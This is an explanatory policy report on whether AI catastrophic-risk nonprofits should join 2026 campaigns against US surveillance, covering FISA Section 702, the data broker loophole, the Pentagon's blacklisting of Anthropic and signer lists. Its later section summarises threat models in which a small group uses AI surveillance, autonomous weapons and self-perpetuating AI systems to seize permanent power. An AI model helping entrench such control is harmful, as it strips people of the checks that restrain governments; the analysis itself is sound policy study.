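# Whether groups working on catastrophic AI risk should join campaigns against surveillance

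## What is being decided, and by whom

In 2026, nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have had to decide whether to take positions on government surveillance too. The question tends to come up through small requests. For example, a civil-liberties group (an organization whose main purpose includes protecting privacy and rights against the state, such as the American Civil Liberties Union) drafts a letter to Congress about warrantless spying. It asks a frontier-risk group, a nonprofit whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, to sign by next week. The frontier-risk group may agree with most of the letter but have nobody on staff who works on surveillance and a board that has never discussed it.

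Campaigners call this a sign-on letter. One organization writes the text, others add their names, and it usually goes to lawmakers. Such letters are frequent. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that 80 groups sent one to Democratic leaders in Congress in November 2026, and Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes another, from more than two dozen groups to the leaders of both parties. A director can answer such a request in an afternoon, but the answer sets a policy, even if nobody writes it down. A group that signs one letter will be asked to sign the next, perhaps about face recognition or deportation, and if it declines, its board and funders will reasonably ask why it signed the first.

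### The groups

US tax law distinguishes two kinds of nonprofit that matter here. A 501(c)(3) takes tax-deductible gifts and may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely on its issues, but donors cannot deduct what they give. The main groups are these:

- The Future of Life Institute, a US 501(c)(3), works to steer AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology away from extreme risks. Built In's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a company directory, dates it to 2014 and lists offices in the US, Britain and Belgium.
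- The Center for AI Safety, in the US, does research, field-building and advocacy to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, and its website terms of 2025 give its form as 501(c)(3).
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, its 501(c)(4) sister, advocates policies to keep the US ahead in AI and to guard against national-security threats from it.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in 2023, lobbies in the US for AI rules. Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, drawn from tax filings, gives its form as 501(c)(4).
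- Encode AI, a US nonprofit that began as a youth movement, presses state legislatures and Congress for AI safety laws.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, also a US nonprofit, tries to alert the public to the dangers of advanced AI.
- ControlAI, a nonprofit that began in Britain, campaigns for lawmakers to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands and has a separate US organization, campaigns for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems.
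- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 501(c)(3) in California, started in technical research and now argues for an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

Anyone interpreting a signature from a peer organization should check that organization's current filings, since it may use both US legal forms, as the Center for AI Safety does. Groups' purposes also vary. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes current harms in its remit, so it only loosely fits the definition of a frontier-risk group and would have less to explain if it took up surveillance. The Center's Action Fund convenes national-security experts as part of its normal work, and some people in that field value the powers that a letter against surveillance would oppose.

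### Section 702

Most of the 2026 letters focus on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The 1978 act ordinarily requires the government to persuade a special court that there is probable cause to think a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for an order on each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification setting out how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep and search what they have collected. The court reviews the certification and may approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct US communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad.

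Foreigners targeted under Section 702 need not be suspected of wrongdoing. It is enough that gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for limits on the program. The Brennan Center gives the example of a journalist in London with sources in the British government. If the government targets that journalist, it also collects the messages Americans send to the journalist. Agencies may not target Americans, but they do search the collected material for Americans' messages without a warrant. The government calls these searches "U.S. person queries," and critics call them "backdoor searches." Reform bills would require a court order before an official reads the contents of such a message, with exceptions for emergencies,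 consent and cyberattacks. A similar requirement failed in the House by one vote in 2024.

In their *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee say that Section 702 contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, and they put the number of foreign targets at about 350,000. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a similar view and treats a warrant rule as potentially dangerous. But the 63 percent covers the whole program, while the dispute over warrants concerns only searches for Americans. On those searches, the Brennan Center cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which reported in 2023 that it had received little justification for the value of close to five million FBI queries. The Brennan Center also cites a 2022 government report of more than 278,000 searches that broke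 the rules. A person can therefore think the program is valuable and still want a warrant requirement.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court approved a year's certification in March, and the transition rules keep that approval in force until it expires. The expiry date is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, if Congress does nothing, agencies must generally seek an order for each target. The administration wants Congress to renew the law sooner. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Democrats are divided. Sledge reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees,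 favor a quick renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes one without major reforms.

### The data broker loophole

The letters usually make a second demand, about government purchases of personal data. The data broker loophole in US law lets agencies buy personal data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. A 1986 statute bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that data brokers barely existed then and Congress wrote nothing about them. The companies can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to an agency.

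Phone apps supply much of the data that brokers sell. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch explains that brokers pay developers to add code to their apps that passes on the phone's location. Brokers also collect data from advertising auctions, which send a phone's advertising identifier and coordinates to many bidders at once. Even a losing bidder can keep the data. Resch and the Brennan Center list the FBI, customs and immigration agencies, and the tax service among the buyers. Presenters at a meeting of California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), estimated federal spending on broker data at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, possibly billions.

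Whether the Constitution lets the government buy location data without a warrant is unsettled. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it compels a phone company to hand over a customer's location history. In *Chatrie*, in June 2026, the Court extended that reasoning to location records that Google holds. Government lawyers maintain that buying data is different from compelling a company to hand it over, and Resch found no court that had squarely ruled on the point. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in March 2026 that the bureau's purchases are lawful and have produced "some valuable intelligence", according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans' location data from brokers for investigations* (2026). Other defenders ask why the police should not buy what any advertiser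 can. The Brennan Center answers that an advertiser cannot arrest, deport or tax anyone. This is a good reason to restrict government purchases, but it doesn't address the private market in the same data.

The loophole and Section 702 are legally separate. Reformers link them because supporters of Section 702 badly want it renewed, and a ban on purchases is more likely to pass as a condition of renewal.

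### The other kinds of surveillance at issue

Analysts' time used to limit how much an agency could learn from purchased data such as bulk location records. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that AI removes this limit. The issue became public in early 2026, when talks broke down between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans. According to press reports that Scott cites, the Pentagon wanted to be able to analyze commercial bulk data such as web browsing and location records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that AI can assemble scattered, innocuous data into a full picture of a person's life. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios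 that the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy.

Facial recognition is a form of biometric surveillance, which means identifying or tracking people by face, voice, iris or other bodily traits. The federal example that critics cite most is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people. In *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (2026), Gibbons-Shapiro writes that agents sometimes trust the app's match over documents such as a birth certificate, and that the software is less accurate on darker skin. Her paper is a graduate student's policy brief that argues for cutting funding for these tools, and it relies largely on press reports and advocates' publications.

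Private companies sell governments commercial spyware for breaking into phones. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool from Paragon that, Gibbons-Shapiro reports, can enter a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Agents can then read Signal or WhatsApp chats, because encryption protects messages only while they travel between phones. When a member of Congress asked about surveillance tools, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged a "specific tool" but did not supply the oversight records she had requested.

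Immigration enforcement systems combine these sources with the government's own files. According to Gibbons-Shapiro, the department has paid Palantir more than $113 million for dashboards that combine records from agencies such as Medicaid and the tax service. An app built on them gives agents a person's likely address and a score for how reliable it is. ICE also uses networks of license plate readers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), federal courts have generally upheld police use of plate readers, although some judges have asked whether AI could eventually make them too intrusive.

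### Levels of involvement

A frontier-risk group has more choices than signing or not signing.

- Silence: the group takes no public position. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the group refused, missed the email or never received one.
- Private help: staff lend technical knowledge to a civil-liberties group or a legislator's office, and the organization says nothing in public.
- A signature: the group adds its name to a text that somebody else wrote.
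- A grant: the group pays another organization to do the work.
- A joint statement: the group writes a text together with one or more partners, and so has a say in every line.
- A campaign: the group commits its own staff and money, over months, to winning a particular change in law or practice.

They differ in money, staff time and public exposure, and a level that is cheap in one respect can be expensive in another.

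### The case for joining and the case against

People who favor joining tend to begin with an argument that frontier-risk groups already make, that AI is advancing faster than the law. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI signed a March 2026 letter on Section 702 that made the same complaint about surveillance. A government that can easily watch its critics may also be harder to hold to account over AI, and any serious regulation of AI will need whistleblowers, reporters and legislators who are not afraid of being watched. Signing a letter takes little time and may earn the goodwill of organizations that know Congress far better than a young AI nonprofit does. It also counters the suspicion that people who worry about future catastrophes are indifferent to present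 harms.

A skeptic on the same board would first point out that few organizations work on catastrophic AI risk, whereas 133 organizations signed the March letter, and one more name is unlikely to have changed a vote. The group probably has no expertise in FISA to offer. Republicans may read a letter about immigration enforcement as opposition to the president and stop listening to the group on AI, and officials of either party who rely on Section 702 may stop listening too. The field also has a problem of its own, because some safety proposals involve monitoring buyers of computing power, users of AI models or data centers. If a group signs a sweeping letter against surveillance and later asks for such a measure, the letter may be quoted against it. Finally, each signature makes the next one harder to decline, and over time the campaigns take up more of the staff's hours.

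A board can look first at what other frontier-risk groups signed in 2026, then ask whether the surveillance in question falls within its mission and whether a position would contradict any monitoring proposal it supports. A bad answer to either question can end the matter. Otherwise, the board has to estimate what allies and credibility a position would bring, how much it would hurt the group's standing with each party, and how much the group would add to a field that civil-liberties groups have worked in for decades. If the board still wants to act, it needs a way to keep the work from drifting off its mission, and it needs to know what tax law and its funders allow. If it has only a week to decide, it should call a lawyer on the first day. The choice between a signature, a grant, a joint statement and a campaign comes last because it depends on the other answers.

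## Which surveillance letters frontier-risk groups have signed

At least four of the nine groups described above signed a letter to Congress about government surveillance in 2026: the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A dispute over a military contract made surveillance an issue in their field. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance.

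### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the company made clear from the start that the military could not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human in the decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo that he wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He asked suppliers to accept "all lawful purposes" as the only standard. Common Cause's *Pete Hegseth vs. Anthropic* says that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their usual safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, and that xAI had also accepted the new standard for classified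 systems.

The Pentagon's and Anthropic's terms differ only where the law permits something that Anthropic would forbid, as with domestic surveillance. Because of the data broker loophole, a contract for all lawful purposes could let the Pentagon run purchased location and browsing records through an AI model. Dario Amodei has said that changing the law on such purchases is Congress's job.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of February. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to make it adapt its model. Anthropic refused. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal supply chain risk determination to 3 March, four days after Hegseth announced it.

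The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under the first, a section of the military code. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judge read this law to require a bad motive by the supplier and found none. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that this law requires no bad motive and upheld the Pentagon's decision. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defense work. Other federal agencies may still use it.

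The majority's reasoning is the best available statement of the Pentagon's case. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. A commander who depends on a model has reason to worry that it might start refusing requests mid-operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the legal test depended on the company's actions, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent.

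On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, among them Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases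 are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not yet decided when Morse wrote.

Frontier-risk groups were a small part of the reaction. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes a court brief that dozens of OpenAI and Google scientists filed in their personal capacities, and a letter to Congress from more than 30 former defense officials and technology policy leaders. Civil-liberties groups welcomed Anthropic's refusal but did not want to depend on it. EFF argued that two parties with spotty records on civil liberties were deciding Americans' privacy in a contract negotiation, and that only Congress and the courts could protect it reliably. The letters that frontier-risk groups signed rest on the same argument.

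### The letter of 26 February

The Alliance for Secure AI wrote to Congress two days before Hegseth's deadline, jointly with Common Cause, a democracy and government ethics watchdog, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization. With only three signers, each represented by a named officer, the letter is closer to a joint statement than an ordinary sign-on letter.

The three groups asked the committees to do three things:

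- call Hegseth and his senior officials to testify about what "all lawful purposes" requires of AI companies;
- obtain documents from the Pentagon and from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons;
- require the Pentagon to report regularly on the AI it uses in classified systems and the rules that govern it.

All of these are forms of oversight. The groups did not ask Congress to ban any kind of surveillance, and they took no position on Section 702 or on purchases of data. They also took care not to look like Anthropic's advocates, writing that the issue was larger than the Pentagon's choice of vendor and that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their rights. That distance matters for a frontier-risk group because it may soon have to criticize Anthropic's own conduct.

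### The letter of 19 March

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI joined The Alliance for Secure AI in signing a much larger letter. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, brought together the 133 signers. Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) gives the text and the full list of signers.

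The signers asked Congress not to renew Section 702, which was due to expire in April, without closing the data broker loophole. They also cited the Pentagon's demand to analyze commercial bulk data, and wrote that the department was "a mere contract dispute away" from using AI to make purchases of such data far more invasive.

The signers asked for only one change in the law, closing the loophole. They did not ask for a rule requiring officials to get a warrant before searching Section 702 material for Americans' messages, although that is the campaign's best-known demand. The Future of Life Institute's signature therefore does not show that it supports a warrant rule. The letter went to the leaders of both parties and does not mention the president.

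A week earlier, Demand Progress and Free Press Action had sent a similar appeal from more than 90 organizations to Democratic leaders alone. Demand Progress announced it in *Civil Rights, Progressive Leaders to Dems* (2026), which advised Democrats not to follow Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to the president, on surveillance. The announcement lists no frontier-risk group among the signers. An AI nonprofit that wants to stay on good terms with both parties would find the later letter easier to sign, because it tied its request to AI and also addressed Republicans. That may be why the three groups signed it, but this is a guess.

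The signers had set a condition for renewing Section 702, but Demand Progress's press release went further, with a headline about urging Congress to "Oppose FISA Reauth". The release named eight of the 133 signers, including the Future of Life Institute, MoveOn and Indivisible. A recognizable AI organization is useful to campaigners for this kind of publicity. Before signing, a director should therefore ask to see the press release as well as the letter, and ask whether it will name the group.

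### The letter of 18 June

Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a shorter letter six days after Section 702 lapsed. The letter went to the chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Judiciary and Intelligence committees, who would write any renewal. None of the other 13 signers is a frontier-risk group (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), and nine of them had also signed the March letter.

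This time the signers asked for the data broker ban and a warrant rule for reading Americans' messages. They argued that AI made both reforms urgent. To support the claim that AI can do in seconds what takes a human investigator hours, they cited a February 2026 preprint by Simon Lermen and colleagues on using language models to identify anonymous people online.

Americans for Responsible Innovation thus took a broader position on Section 702 than the three groups that had signed in March. It has also published a piece on how Congress can keep AI from turbocharging mass surveillance, which Brown (2026) links to in the opinion article *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*. This is consistent with the group's view that current harms are part of its work.

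### The requests keep coming

Civil-liberties groups sent at least six other letters on surveillance between March and November. The signers of the 1 June letter made four demands (EPIC, 2026): the warrant rule, the data broker ban, a narrower definition of the companies that the government can compel to help with Section 702 collection, and a stronger role for the outside lawyers who advise the secret court. Other letters followed on 11 June, 19 August and 12 November. In a November letter to Democratic leaders, 80 groups also called for limits on license plate data and on spying by immigration agencies.

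Public accounts of these six letters name some of the signers, and none of those named is a frontier-risk group. Such groups did sign three other letters, so campaigners produced nine in about nine months. Most repeat the same one or two demands, but by November campaigners were also making requests about immigration enforcement.

### The bills behind the letters

None of the three letters endorses a current bill by name, but several bills would do what the signers asked. EPIC supports three of them. Each would renew Section 702 while requiring court approval both for searches of Americans' messages and for purchases of their data:

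- The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the first version in 2023, with Representatives Warren Davidson, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat.
- The Security and Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026, or SAFE Act. Lee and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the first version in 2024.
- The Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026. Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, introduced the first version in 2023.

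Sponsors can change from one Congress to the next, so a board should check the current list before calling any of these bills bipartisan. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, has a separate bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, which would require probable cause before federal law enforcement can access Americans' private digital data. According to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, the bill has been in the House Judiciary Committee since April.

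The data broker ban has come closer to passing than most proposals of its kind. The March letter recounts its history in a footnote. The House once adopted it without objection as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in 2024 a bipartisan majority passed it as a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The Senate never voted on that bill, but it rejected the same reform as an amendment to the 2024 renewal of Section 702. Montana's legislature unanimously adopted a version for state agencies in 2025.

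The ban also has support outside the usual coalition, in the AI industry and on the right. On 10 June, Amodei published policy proposals that included it. *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, quoted him with approval and urged Congress to finish the job.

The warrant rule is more contested, and the evidence since 2024 does not clearly favor either side. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that, by the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Defenders of the program can fairly argue that internal rules are working. But in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts pull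 up Americans' messages without the approvals, justifications or records that the law requires. The official count may leave out any unrecorded searches, and outsiders cannot judge how many because the ruling is still secret.

### What has happened to Section 702

Congress has adopted neither reform. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April, but Congress passed short extensions that carried it to 12 June. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until April 2029. Under that bill, FBI lawyers rather than supervisors would approve searches for Americans, the office of the Director of National Intelligence would review every search monthly, and knowing violations of the search rules would be crimes. The bill had no warrant requirement, and House leaders brought it up under a procedure that barred floor amendments. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way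 to Renew Section 702?* gives the most detailed account of the votes, drawing on press reports and congressional summaries.

On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking the bill up. Seven Republicans opposed it, including Lee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day.

The letters should not be credited with this. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law until Trump replaced him. Sledge describes the result as a collapse in Democratic support, but not a permanent one. Senior Democrats began calling for renewal again once Jay Clayton had the job. If the letters had persuaded them that the program was unacceptable without reform, the change of director would have mattered less. The letters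 may have strengthened members who already wanted a warrant rule, but the record contains no measure of that effect.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and both sides expect the Congress that begins in January to be friendlier to reform. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill before then. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before January because he expects "a very different 702" if it waits. Senator Mark Warner thinks attaching the renewal to a larger bill is the only way to pass it this year. Durbin called renewal this year unrealistic, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes using the defense bill.

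House and Senate negotiators write the final defense bill, and members then vote on the whole of it. If the renewal were part of that bill, a member who wanted a warrant rule could protest only by voting against the defense budget. Congress attached a short extension of Section 702 to the defense bill in 2023. The signers of the 12 November letter asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill and any other must-pass legislation.

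Supporters of a quick renewal argue that phone and internet companies may stop cooperating when the current court approval expires on 17 March 2027. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replies that the government can apply for a new approval, and that the old one stays in force until the court rules on the application. Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications the agencies collect. His testimony weakens the case for a quick renewal but does not rule out problems after March.

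By late October neither chamber's version of the defense bill contained a renewal. In early December negotiators were still working on the final text, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, and party leaders were considering merging it with a bill to fund the government, whose current funding runs out on 11 December. If the renewal fails this year, the same coalition will probably make the same two demands in early 2027, with a better chance of success. A frontier-risk group that declined in 2026 may then get another chance, when its position could matter more.

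### Which group signed what

The table records signatures on the three letters whose full signer lists are public. The second and third concern Section 702 and data purchases. None of the three contains a request to Congress about facial recognition, spyware or immigration enforcement.

| Group | 26 February: investigate the Pentagon's demands on AI companies | 19 March: no renewal of Section 702 without a ban on warrantless data purchases | 18 June: the same ban, plus a warrant rule for Americans' messages |
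|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Signed | Not a signer |
| Future of Life Institute | Not a signer | Signed | Not a signer |
| Encode AI | Not a signer | Signed | Not a signer |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not a signer | Not a signer | Signed |
| Center for AI Safety | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |
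| ControlAI | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |
| PauseAI | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |
| MIRI | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |

(The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed in March, is a different organization from the Center for AI Safety.)

A group's absence from a letter does not show that it refused to sign or that it has no view. The Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and The Alliance for Secure AI all signed the March letter asking for the data broker ban, but none of them signed the June letter, which repeats that request. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed in June but not in March. It would be odd to infer from this that any of these groups changed its mind in three months.

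The simplest explanation for a group's absence from a letter is that nobody asked it to sign. The February letter had three signers and the June letter had 14, so most nonprofits in Washington signed neither. Organizers send drafts to groups they already know, and a young AI nonprofit may not be on the mailing list. An invitation can also arrive too late for a group whose board must approve every public position. Some organizations sign only letters they helped write, or only those on their main subject, and would have declined even a letter they agreed with.

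Other explanations do involve a judgment about surveillance. A group may think that Section 702 is valuable and a warrant rule dangerous, or that it would lose access to one party by signing. It may also support the reform but prefer to help a legislator's office in private. These reasons would lead a board to different decisions, and readers cannot tell from a list of signers which one applies.

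Geography also explains some of the pattern. All three letters concern American law and went to the US Congress, so they don't show what the groups with European roots or offices have done about surveillance law in Britain or the European Union.

A board that wants to cite a peer's example should therefore cite only the signatures. Four groups with different legal forms and purposes have signed letters on surveillance, so a frontier-risk group that signs one would not be the first. The five blank rows do not show that the other groups considered signing and decided against it. If a board thinks that the Center for AI Safety or MIRI had a good reason not to sign, it can ask them, and their reason will be more useful than the fact that they did not sign.

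## Checking whether surveillance belongs to the group's mission

Most of the nine groups exist to prevent extreme harm from AI, and a warrant rule for FBI searches does not obviously prevent any. A campaign against surveillance belongs to their mission only if surveillance today makes a catastrophe more likely later. People who believe that it does usually argue as follows:

1. AI makes it cheap to watch a whole population.
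2. Cheap watching removes checks that have restrained or ended oppressive governments, such as officials who defect and citizens who organize protests.
3. A government free of those checks could stay in power indefinitely, which would be about as bad as extinction.
4. The laws and habits that a country adopts now affect what its government can do once the technology is ready.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) makes the fullest case that a dictatorship could become permanent. It was written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that AI makes surveillance cheap and that the law should change now. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for 80,000 Hours by Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take power. Surveillance plays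 only a small part in it. A director who cites all three in support of a letter on Section 702 is combining arguments made for different purposes.

### Cheap watching

The claim about cost has the best support. An agency that recorded everything used to need people to review the recordings, so it had to choose its targets first. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an explainer from 2024, describes how AI can quickly search a city's phone calls and camera footage for one person. Because the recordings already exist, an agency can also look back at what somebody did before anyone suspected them.

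In their court brief on the Anthropic case, employees of OpenAI and Google wrote that the United States had about 70 million surveillance cameras in 2018. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes their conclusion that the devices needed to watch the whole population continuously are already in place. But those cameras are in airports, parking lots and shops, and many belong to private owners, so no agency can look through all of them. When analysis costs little, an agency is limited mainly by its access to the recordings, and the law can govern that access.

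In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) repeats his warning about what AI can do with the records that agencies buy. He has a stake in the issue because his company is fighting the Pentagon in court over it. He also supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so his statement is good support for a ban on data purchases but much weaker support for a campaign against Section 702, a foreign intelligence program.

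### Surveillance and resistance

According to Clare, three forces have ended totalitarian governments: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the instability that can follow when a leader dies or steps down. He thinks AI could weaken all three. A state with far better AI could defeat or intimidate its rivals. Surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement while it was still small. A dictator could instruct an AI system to pursue his goals after his death, and engineers could copy the system and correct errors in the copies so that its goals never changed.

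Domestic surveillance mainly helps a government suppress resistance at home, which was often not what brought these governments down. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, all of them Clare's own examples, and even perfect surveillance of their own people might not have prevented those defeats.

Surveillance also only partly prevents defection. Soldiers have sometimes refused orders they thought tyrannical. Surveillance may identify an officer who is thinking of refusing, but an army of autonomous weapons makes his refusal irrelevant. Hadshar extends the point to the whole economy. If machines do most of the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force because people have no labor to withhold and no way to compel anyone. Citizens could then be powerless even with complete privacy.

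As Clare acknowledges, new technology can also help dissidents share information. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of people, and the government still fell in 1989. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that people had to compile and read those files, and that AI removes this limit. But nobody has observed a government with modern AI for long enough to know whether it makes organized opposition impossible or only harder.

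Surveillance is one of several dangers that Amodei listed in a January 2026 essay, along with swarms of autonomous weapons, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Surveillance is probably most important in the years before armies and workplaces are automated, when a would-be autocrat still needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate and their ability to organize against him still matters.

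### The odds of permanent rule

Clare roughly estimates that, over the next century or so, there is a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that some leader or group then attempts it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent, or roughly 1 in 330. He says he is unsure of every number. The 5 percent is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be higher for anyone who thinks surveillance would cripple resistance.

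Suppose, for illustration, that strong limits on surveillance in the leading countries cut the chance of success from 5 percent to 4. By the same calculation, the overall risk would fall by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. That is a large benefit if the outcome is as bad as extinction. But it would require strong limits in several countries at once, and a US ban on data purchases would achieve only a fraction of it.

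The economist Bryan Caplan, whose figures Clare reproduces, gives a higher estimate over a much longer period. He sees a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that a group worried about permanent tyranny should care a great deal about whether rival states survive, and American privacy law hardly affects that. Caplan also fears that governments will adopt widespread surveillance to prevent catastrophes, including those from AI.

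US law matters more if the concern is totalitarianism in a single country. Clare suggests that totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future by becoming entrenched in one powerful country. Domestic limits on surveillance could make the United States less likely to become that country, but they would do nothing to reduce the risk in China.

### Whether today's law would bind a later government

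A law banning agencies from buying location data would not deter a president who is prepared to cancel elections. Hadshar raises this problem for safeguards in general, since people in authority may "simply remove mitigations" that get in their way. Officials can also break a rule in secret. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post from inside OpenAI about the company's Pentagon contract, argues that carrying out laws matters more than making them. It adds that the public might never have heard of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the agency's files. More recently, in March 2026, the surveillance court objected to search filters that bypassed the required approvals.

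The best reply is that a country rarely moves from lawful to lawless government in a day, and what it sets up during the change stays in place.

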